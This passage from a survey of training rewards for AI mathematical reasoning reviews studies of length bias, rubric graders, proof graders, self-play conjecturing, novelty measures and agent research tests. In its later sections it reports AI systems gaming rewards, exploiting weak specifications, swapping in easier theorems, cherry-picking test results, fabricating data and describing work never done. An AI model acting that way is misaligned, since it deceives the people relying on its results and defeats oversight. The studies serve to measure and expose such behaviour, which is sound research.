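Models can also write more for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues identified a bias in GRPO, whose division by response length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong attempt. They argue that this bias may partly explain why the responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training. They found the same division by length in many open-source versions of PPO, an older training algorithm.

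Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by the same constant for every attempt. Under GRPO, wrong attempts of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens at the same problem receive the same total penalty. With a constant divisor, each token in both attempts receives the same penalty, so the longer attempt's total penalty is ten times as large. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the bias to such averaging choices rather than to verifiable rewards themselves, and notes that the correction makes updates noisier.

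The bias favours short attempts among right ones and long attempts among wrong ones, so *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether it explained why models trained only on right attempts performed differently from those trained only on wrong ones. The trends were the same after switching to Dr. GRPO, so the bias did not explain them. For developers, the typical symptom, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that responses keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat.

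Dr. GRPO is also one of the recipes that omit division by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, six calculations earned a small style bonus over two explanatory proofs. Without this division, each calculation would get an advantage of +0.025 instead of +0.577, and each proof would get −0.075 instead of −1.732.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade written proofs, rewarding them only for a correct final verdict, and found that responses could become too short or too long depending on how training weighted them. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs in a few words, whereas rejecting one required a long search for the error, and GRPO's weighting reinforced the short acceptances. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gives every token in a group equal weight, which gave long responses more total influence and encouraged repetitive text. Combining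 the two, with 60% of the weight on GRPO's version, kept lengths stable.

Yang and colleagues also withheld the reward when garbled reasoning happened to end in the right verdict. In the failures they inspected, the model often broke down within five to ten steps after such reasoning appeared. With both fixes, their largest model judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training.

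The response lengths in these studies include the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, so longer responses during training are weak evidence that a reward favours long proofs.

### How a better rubric score produced worse answers

A rubric can fail because the grader misapplies it or because it leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A grader decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

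One experiment compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference and was not used in training. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured grader error as the share of the model's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So towards the end, most of the model's new credit came from satisfying the grader without meeting the criteria. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise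 when they trained on medical questions with the weak grader, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

The graders made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, they credited points that were not in the answer, and they accepted a related claim in place of the required one. In about 17% of the cases, the answer contained the right claim but lacked the reason, contrast or qualification that the rubric required. This is a bad sign for any plan to reward explanation by rubric, because such a grader would need to detect when a reason is missing.

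Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a grader that applies the rubric well is enough. They took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the earlier model on 78.4%. The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

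| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and only 8.6% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. For example, a rubric might have nine equally weighted points for content and one for making no false claims. Even a perfect grader would then give 0.4 to a short, accurate answer that covers three of the content points and 0.6 to a long answer that covers six but includes two falsehoods, so training would reinforce the long answer.

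The model's behaviour fits this account. During training, its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of content criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

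Better grading helped. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in that best case, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the earlier model's in only 37.6% of comparisons.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The judges were language models, instructed in the medical comparison to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible, but they favour the earlier model. Each setting also had only one training run.

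The experiment used medical and scientific questions, and the model did not train on proofs. The scientific questions came from three general collections, and the paper does not report how many, if any, were mathematical. The findings concern factual correctness, length and apparent completeness, and may apply only partly to mathematics. Completeness matters more in a proof than in a medical answer, because a missing step can invalidate the proof. But a proof can be complete and correct and still be far too long to learn from.

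### Graders trained to find gaps in proofs

Experiments with written proofs have produced better results, at least for correctness. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to score a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had a fatal error. Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the grader earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

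Under this training, a grader could still earn full reward if it gave a flawed proof the right score but invented the errors it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The second grader's average rating of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

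The prover also had to assess its own work. After each proof it wrote an analysis and gave itself a score. Its reward was 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment score multiplied two numbers: how close the model's own score came to the grader's, and how accurate its analysis was. Working through the formula gives these rewards:

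| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with an accurate analysis | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with an accurate analysis | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with an accurate analysis | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot find a proof therefore does better by admitting it than by bluffing. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, training rewards the honest verdict because something checks it.

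With a large search at test time, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts judged the final proofs, so these scores did not come from the grader that had supplied the reward.

The scoring scheme rewards correctness and one kind of clarity, because a proof scores 1 only if all its steps are clearly justified. None of the three levels depends on whether the proof explains why the theorem holds. The scheme probably also favours fuller proofs, since a proof that omits details loses half a point. That was a reasonable aim, because the model that wrote the first practice proofs had tended to produce short, incorrect ones.

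In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used related methods to train a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate about 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then trained it on Olympiad problems, using another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to grade its proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each problem, which gave points for intermediate results, listed claims that earn nothing, and deducted points for particular gaps. For a problem about a sequence, one rubric gave 4 points for showing that the sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic.

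| Stage | IMO-ProofBench (%) | ProofBench (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With repeated attempts at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

The first two benchmarks score written proofs, and the third scores final answers. Imitation produced nearly all of the training gain on IMO-ProofBench, but reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench. It also added 10 points on the final-answer benchmark, although the model had not trained on questions that ask only for an answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training rubrics and also graded the proofs in these tests, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

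Qu and colleagues checked for specification gaming by having an experienced member of the team read a sample of the proofs. This evaluator agreed with the automatic grader on most problems and found no clear evidence of gaming. The one large disagreement was over a computation-heavy solution to an IMO problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models often tried similar approaches to that problem, so the team did not consider the solution an attempt to fool the grader.

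Reinforcement learning on the starting model made its responses longer. Imitation lengthened them much more, with some running to hundreds of thousands of tokens as the model repeated itself, and reinforcement learning then shortened them. The rubrics called for specific steps towards one conclusion and deducted points for gaps, which probably helps explain the contrast with the medical model, whose answers grew much longer.

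All of this depends on graders rejecting flawed proofs, which many fail to do. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral problems, with experts' verdicts on each. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. A prover trained against such a grader would be rewarded for most of its invalid proofs.

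To build a stricter grader, Kong and colleagues trained a model on expert annotations and rewarded it for its reasons as well as its verdicts. The grader accepted a proof only if all eight independent grading passes accepted it. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 76.1% and 51.6% for the model they started from.

The eight-pass rule itself reduced the share of invalid proofs the grader accepted only from 23% to 15%. If errors had been independent across the eight passes, with the same error rate on every proof, the grader would have accepted fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000, and the share of valid proofs it accepted would have fallen from 81.4% to about 19%. That share fell only to 79.4%. The grader therefore mostly repeated its errors on the same proofs, and extra passes help only with errors it detects some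 of the time.

Kong and colleagues used this grader to score a benchmark, not to train a prover, so its value as a reward is untested. Another model they tested, GPT-5.5, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the full collection, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a serious error. A prover rewarded by that grader might learn to spell out every routine step, which would make its proofs safer to accept but the main idea harder to find.

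### Computation instead of structure

None of these experiments scored proofs for insight. The closest evidence comes from Qu and colleagues, who read QED-Nano's proofs and found them well structured, explicit and easy to follow, but with a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. They write that QED-Nano, like most language models, tends to compute rather than spot an elegant structural idea early on. They suggest that this "likely reflects the style of reasoning that current RL procedures optimize for".

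That is an informed guess by the people who trained the model, and it agrees with the calculation in which the more common style grows under a neutral reward. But they did not compare how often the model relied on computation before and after reinforcement learning. The model could have picked up the habit from the DeepSeekMath-V2 proofs it imitated, or from its original training. A small model may also rely on computation because that is what it can do reliably. Brevity is not a good measure of insight either. The same evaluator found that another model, Nomos-1, wrote concise proofs that could read elegantly but made mistakes harder to detect.

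An experiment outside proof writing shows more directly how a reward can fail to produce a general idea. Moya and colleagues describe a study by Lukas Helff and others in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the response labelled the given examples correctly, and the trained models often failed the assigned task by listing the labels one by one instead of inferring the rule. The mathematical equivalent would be a valid proof that works through a long list of cases without finding what they have in common.

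## Training experiments that reward interest, novelty or clarity

Developers who want insight could try to reward it directly instead of hoping that it comes with correct proofs. They would need a property that a program can score and that usually accompanies insight. Researchers have tried or proposed the difficulty of a new theorem, the similarity of a new concept to those in textbooks, the distance of a proof from known proofs, and the ease with which a weaker model can check it. As with the incomplete rubrics in the medical experiment, the results depend heavily on what each score leaves out.

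### Models that invent their own theorems

A prover that trains on a fixed list of theorems eventually stops improving, because it can already prove the easy ones and earns no reward on the hard ones. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) addressed this with self-play, in which one language model takes two roles. As the conjecturer, it reads a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a new statement. As the prover, it makes 32 attempts to prove the new statement, and Lean checks them.

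The conjecturer then trains on the statements that pass three tests. The prover must succeed in 1 to 8 of its 32 attempts, and the successful proof must use the given lemma. An "elegancy" filter then divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and discards the lowest fifth. A 400-character statement with a 200-character proof scores 0.5, while a 40-character statement with a proof of the same length scores 5. The filter is meant to remove statements that are hard only because they are complicated. Finally, Dong and Ma weight the remaining statements so that their topics resemble those of the theorems still unproved. Without this step, the conjecturer could do well by repeating one kind of statement.

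The prover's training also favours short proofs. It multiplies each proof's weight by e^(−0.001L), where L is the proof's length, so 100 extra units of length reduce the weight by about 10%.

None of this rewards a conjecture for being interesting. Dong and Ma wanted exercises of suitable difficulty, and training on them improved the prover. In the Lean experiment, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method. One reason for the improvement is that the model's own conjectures gave it far more successful proofs to learn from. In a parallel experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of the 2.5 million attempts made at one stage on the collection's unproved statements succeeded, whereas the model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures.

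Dong and Ma print three conjectures that they selected by hand. One generalizes the value of an infinite sum by replacing the factor √5/4 with a variable a, although it keeps an unnecessary condition that a is at most 1. Another starts from the theorem that n − 1 divides n^k − 1, and claims that dividing x^n − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is weaker than the theorem it came from. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" but suggest that it may help the model connect its techniques in algebra and number theory. A statement can apparently be a useful exercise for a model without being worth publishing as a theorem.

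### The drift towards complicated theorems

A tangled statement can be as hard to prove as a deep one, so a reward for difficulty may produce either. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a drift towards artificially complex theorems that are not fundamental. Chen and Li cite STP's need for an elegancy filter and Minimo, an earlier self-play system that learns from scratch, whose conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

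Chen and Li model the set of all theorems as a graph, in which two theorems are linked if every prover of a given kind has a similar chance of proving both. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer finds. If the graph is well connected, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially. For example, if at least half of the links from the members of any finite set of theorems lead outside the set, and training fails on at most 5% of the theorems in each round, their formula gives a lower bound on the number of provable theorems that grows by about 18% per round.

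That number can be a poor measure of what the prover has learned, because the problems counted could be ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover has learned. In one illustration, two provers have each learned six theorems. The first prover's theorems all lie deep inside one cluster, while the second's give access to two clusters, so the second has more diverse knowledge.

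Their diversity measure for a set of training theorems follows a random walk. Start at a theorem drawn from the set, take τ random steps along the links, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. If π(x) is the long-run probability of being at x, the diversity is

1 / Σ q(x)²/π(x)

In a graph of ten theorems with equal long-run probabilities, the diversity is 1 if the walk is equally likely to end at any of the ten. If it can end at only five of them, each equally likely, the diversity is 0.5.

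The improved conjecturer chooses among neighbouring theorems to maximise this number. Chen and Li prove that this helps in a graph made of tight clusters. If each cluster has 100 theorems and each theorem has links to four other clusters, an ordinary random walk leaves its cluster on about 4% of steps, while the improved conjecturer would leave on roughly 80%.

This result is theoretical, and no training run supports it yet. Chen and Li believe that a lack of diversity is related to the drift towards complicated theorems, but their measure does not test whether a theorem is fundamental. It links theorems using provers' success rates, which need not reflect shared ideas. A conjecturer could therefore still score well by producing tedious theorems, provided they came from many clusters rather than one.

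### Learning which concepts are interesting

Mathematicians also choose which concepts to define, a step that self-play on theorem statements mostly leaves out. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them. For example, it can start from the relation "y is x times z" and define "x divides y" by requiring that some such z exists. The number of possible definitions grows so fast that the program needs a score to choose which ones to develop.

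The score is a short Python program. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes and revises many such programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that lead to the largest amount of known mathematics. To measure this, Tsoukalas and colleagues listed 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook, and 67 items for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. Each new item on the list earns one point, and each run lasts 60 seconds. Their search method, EvoAbstract, extends the older FunSearch by extracting useful pieces of successful programs for reuse in later ones.

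They compared the evolved scores with random choice, with scores GPT-4o wrote without evolution, and with several scores the designers of HR, a system from 2000, wrote by hand. The table gives the average number of listed items found per run.

| How the program chose concepts | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
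| Novelty (hand-written) | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Comprehensibility (hand-written) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 scores | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 scores | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Starting from zero, the successor function and equality, the evolved scores led to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Starting from basic arithmetic, they led to powers and prime numbers.

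Among the hand-written scores, comprehensibility, which favours concepts that take few steps to construct, did best. GPT-4o's scores tended to favour long constructions and many connections, and on average did little better than chance. In this small setting, rewarding simplicity led the program to more textbook concepts than rewarding apparent depth did, but simplicity alone did not get it far once it needed more complex concepts.

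Tsoukalas and colleagues' comparison favoured the evolved scores, because it used the same lists of items that the search had selected them for finding. One score overrated equality, which is important early on, and so produced many redundant or empty statements. The program rarely found the textbook's conjectures, and by the time it discovered prime numbers it had usually accumulated too many other concepts to do much with primes. In the finite field, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always zero.

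A textbook is a sensible standard because it contains ideas that people have found worth teaching. But a concept missing from the list earns no reward, however useful it might become. The method can reward a program for rediscovering what mathematicians already value, and the hope is that the resulting score also works on mathematics they have not yet explored.

### How far apart are two proofs?

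A reward for novelty needs a way to distinguish a new argument from an old one in different words. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) compared 19 measures of the distance between proofs, using five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Three are versions of Euclid's proof, which multiplies the primes in any finite set, adds 1, and takes a prime factor of the result, which cannot be in the set. One version moves this argument into a separate lemma, and another breaks one of its steps into smaller ones. The fourth proof, Christian Goldbach's, uses a sequence of numbers that share no prime factors with each other, and the fifth, Hillel Furstenberg's, uses topology. Nikolaou then tested 18 measures on 19 Lean proofs of three theorems.

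In a paper dated 23 November 2026, he warns that a prover rewarded for novelty will exploit any differences that the novelty measure counts by mistake. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that two proofs are identical by that measure.

| Trick | A measure it can fool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables | Number of edits that turn one proof into the other | A copy of Euclid's proof with new names counts as different |
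| Taking a detour through a lemma | The same edit count | Euclid's proof with a lemma has a similarity of 0.51 to the original, as does Furstenberg's proof |
| Splitting a step | Ratio of the proofs' sizes | Euclid's proof in smaller steps scores 0.65, while Goldbach's scores 0.91 |
| Using an equivalent lemma from another area | Overlap in vocabulary | The argument stays the same but its terms change |

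The most reliable measures compared everything that two proofs depend on, directly or through other results. They ranked the proofs as Nikolaou expected for all three Lean theorems, and showed no difference when he only moved part of an argument into a lemma. But splitting steps could still distort the scores. In Lean, the version of Euclid's proof with smaller steps had a similarity of 0.71 to the original, compared with 0.88 for Goldbach's proof, because the extra steps used a different part of the library.

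The similarity measures were even more misleading when a proof cited a powerful theorem. One Lean proof takes two lines to deduce that there are infinitely many primes from the fact that the sum of their reciprocals diverges. Its similarity to Euclid's proof was only 0.33 on the dependency measure and below 0.2 on most of the 18 measures. Yet this proof, which looked the newest, was Euclid's argument with a great deal added, because the library's proof that the sum diverges relies on Euclid's theorem nine links down its chain of dependencies.

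For these reasons, Nikolaou wants to report a profile of several measures rather than one number. The profile would record the level at which two proofs coincide, such as text, cited results or computation, and how far apart they are at that level. A prover could not score well just by renaming variables, because other measures would still show a match. The two-line proof looks new on most measures, so the profile would also check separately whether a proof relies on a library version of the theorem it proves.

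Even measures designed in good faith differ on what makes two proofs the same. Nikolaou ran formal proofs as programs that take a finite set of primes and return a prime outside it. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs both return 211, while Goldbach's returns 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs gave the same output on all 1,024 sets he tried, though they use very different concepts. This match depends partly on how he turned one topological step into a computation, and it disappeared with a different choice. The same problem arises with the two proofs of the two-squares rule. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the Gaussian-integer proof computes the same two numbers as the proof by direct calculation. A measure based on what proofs compute could easily miss the difference that matters to a reader.

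Nikolaou himself decided which proofs count as the same, similar or different, and has prepared a survey in which mathematicians would rate 51 pairs. He has not trained a prover on any of the measures. He suggests that a machine proof's distance from the nearest human proof might indicate how hard it is to read. If so, rewarding distance to encourage novelty could make proofs less clear.

### Proofs that a weaker model can check

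Researchers have also tested whether training models for clarity helps human readers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers became accurate, but their solutions became harder for people with limited time to check, even though the reward did not penalize clarity.

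Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. In each round, the verifier trains on the prover's solutions from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against the improved verifier. The sneaky role matters because a verifier trained only on honest solutions might learn to treat a confident style as evidence of correctness.

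Over the training rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the reward used no human judgements. Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising that training solutions to be clear to a small model also made them clearer to people. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training produced a model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. The paper calls this loss of accuracy in exchange for clarity a legibility tax. A later study, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

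Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model could check them, with a penalty for changing the final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the original game, which trains one model to do both jobs, reached 22.3%. However, that model could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the gap.

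The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They saw little improvement in clarity in a preliminary experiment with an even smaller verifier, so the choice of verifier seems to matter. The translator is also required to preserve only the solver's answer, not its argument. This may not matter for a grade-school problem, but people usually want to understand the argument in a research proof.

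In these experiments, a solution is legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct. Experts look for more than that when they grade exposition, and Kirchner and colleagues say this definition may not capture everything people want from a legible solution. The two-squares calculation, for example, is legible in this narrow sense.

### Applying the rewards to the two-squares rule

The entries below use the two proofs of the two-squares rule to show how each reward relates to insight. They follow from how the rewards work, since neither proof was part of these experiments.

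| Reward | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of invented theorems | Once the prover can handle every case of the form a² + nb² by one idea, further cases become too easy to earn a reward | A pointless variant that the prover finds hard earns as much as a fruitful one |
| Diversity of theorems | The conjecturer gains little by listing case after case | Two unrelated but dull theorems may score better than two that share an important idea |
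| Resemblance to a textbook | The norm of a Gaussian integer earns a point if it is on the list | A new concept of equal value earns nothing |
| Distance between proofs | The Gaussian-integer proof counts as more than a rewording of the calculation | If the Gaussian-integer proof came first, the calculation would count as equally novel |
| Ease of checking | Both proofs have steps that a reader can verify | The calculation may score higher, since it needs no new concepts |

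A more direct test would follow Avigad's view that understanding consists of abilities. Readers would see one of the two proofs and then try to prove the rule for a² + 2b². If readers of the Gaussian-integer proof succeeded more often, the difference would measure something the proof had taught them. A weaker model could stand in for the readers during training, as the small verifier did in Kirchner and colleagues' work, but researchers would have to check that what helps the model also helps people. None of the experiments described above rewarded a proof for what its readers could do afterwards.

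## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Tests of AI agents use models that have already been trained, whereas in the training experiments researchers changed a reward and observed the effect on a model. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code runner or web search. Researchers give agents tasks that resemble research and look for specification gaming in the results. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, these tests can show how often a behaviour occurs but seldom whether a reward signal caused it.

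### Proving a different theorem

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to write complete proofs for open research questions without human help. In experiments with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the models sometimes changed the problem. A model might alter a quantifier (a phrase such as "for every" or "there exists"), add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, and then present its proof, which could be entirely correct, as a proof of the original theorem.

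Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. Each of these changes makes it easy:

| Change | New statement | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantifier | Infinitely many even numbers are sums of two primes | 2p = p + p for every prime p |
| Extra assumption | Every even number n > 2 is a sum of two primes if n/2 is prime | n = n/2 + n/2 |
| Weaker conclusion | Every even number greater than 2 is a sum of primes | Add up enough 2s |
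| Special case | Every even number from 4 to 100 is a sum of two primes | Check 49 cases |

These are clearly different from Goldbach's conjecture. In a research problem with half a page of conditions, changing one word can also produce a different problem, and the change can be easy to miss.

Lean doesn't protect against a misstated theorem if the model also writes the formal statement. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, not that the statement matches what the author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every N there is a number p > N such that p is prime *and* p + 2 is prime. Suppose the formal version instead requires a number p > N such that *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Then p = 2N + 4 always works. It is even and greater than 2, so it isn't prime, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean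 would correctly accept this proof, and a reward based on Lean's check would be 1. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and the result of the check would think the model had proved the twin prime conjecture.

People make such mistakes innocently, because formal statements are hard to write. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a result at the frontier of mathematics, expert mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*).

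Tan also shows that when training rewards proofs of faulty statements, models can learn to exploit the faults. The models were trained to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a computer proves that a program meets a written specification. Reinforcement learning raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For instance, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work over several turns, and the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training changed, comparing the two results does not show how much of the first came from exploiting weak specifications.

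As a remedy, An and colleagues have a separate model compare the proved statement with the original word by word. Their system also checks citations, because models often invented or misquoted theorems, and hides the prover's working from the models that check the proof. In one configuration the checkers accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the mathematicians who contributed the problems agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but a system that was wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still get 17 right in a row about one time in 20.

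An and colleagues describe the altered problems as reward hacking, but they do not report how often models altered a problem or test whether training made them do it. A model that had misread the question could produce the same text.

They also found that models wrote out routine steps and well-known lemmas at length but passed over the hardest step with a word like "clearly". Most of the text in such a proof covers the steps that readers least need explained. Their system therefore makes the prover mark the key original step so the checkers can see whether it is really there.

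### Convenient benchmarks and selected results

An AI scientist system tries to carry out a whole research project, from hypothesis to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on machine-learning research. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the models could not have seen it in training.

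One experiment asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. When the list showed the best previous score on each dataset, which hinted at how easy it was, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. Without those scores, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

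Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems report whichever measure makes their results look better. They defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that each gave the better score in some runs. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score, so its choice was arbitrary but not selective reporting.

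The clearest bias appeared when the systems chose which of five experiments to pursue or report. Good practice is to choose by training and validation results and keep the test data for a final check. Luo and colleagues swapped the test results so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and the one with the worst had the best. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

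This is an example of regressional Goodhart. If five methods are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.2 points too high. But the score used to pick an experiment is not a training reward, because it doesn't change any model's parameters. The designers of both systems also let the component that picks experiments see the test results, so the problem may lie more in the design than in anything the models learned.

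Neither system trained on the test data. Both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and did not always mention this in the papers they wrote. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracy between 97% and 100%, although wrong labels in the test data should have limited it to about 70% or 80%.

### Missing data and misplaced numbers

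Later studies gave agents tasks that could not be completed honestly. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 such scenarios for *SciIntegrity-Bench* and gave the agent a way to stop and explain why. In one, the data file contained only column headings. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows from it, then produced statistics and a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

Human annotators reviewed 231 runs across seven models and found misconduct in 15.6% of them, and either misconduct or seriously flawed work in 34.2%. All seven models made up data when the real data were missing, and only some admitted it. None looked at test data improperly or reported only its favourable measures. Yang, Liu and Xu conclude that models have learned the explicit rules of data science better than they have learned to stop.

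Yang, Liu and Xu then removed the parts of the instructions that pressed the agent to complete the task. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models made up data just as often, but without the pressure they admitted it more often. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for producing output and not for withholding it. This is plausible, but they had no differently trained version of the same model to compare. The models they tested are also well behind the newest ones.

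*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on real open problems. Ten scientists, most of them with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful one must contain. Nine agents were given these requirements, and each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

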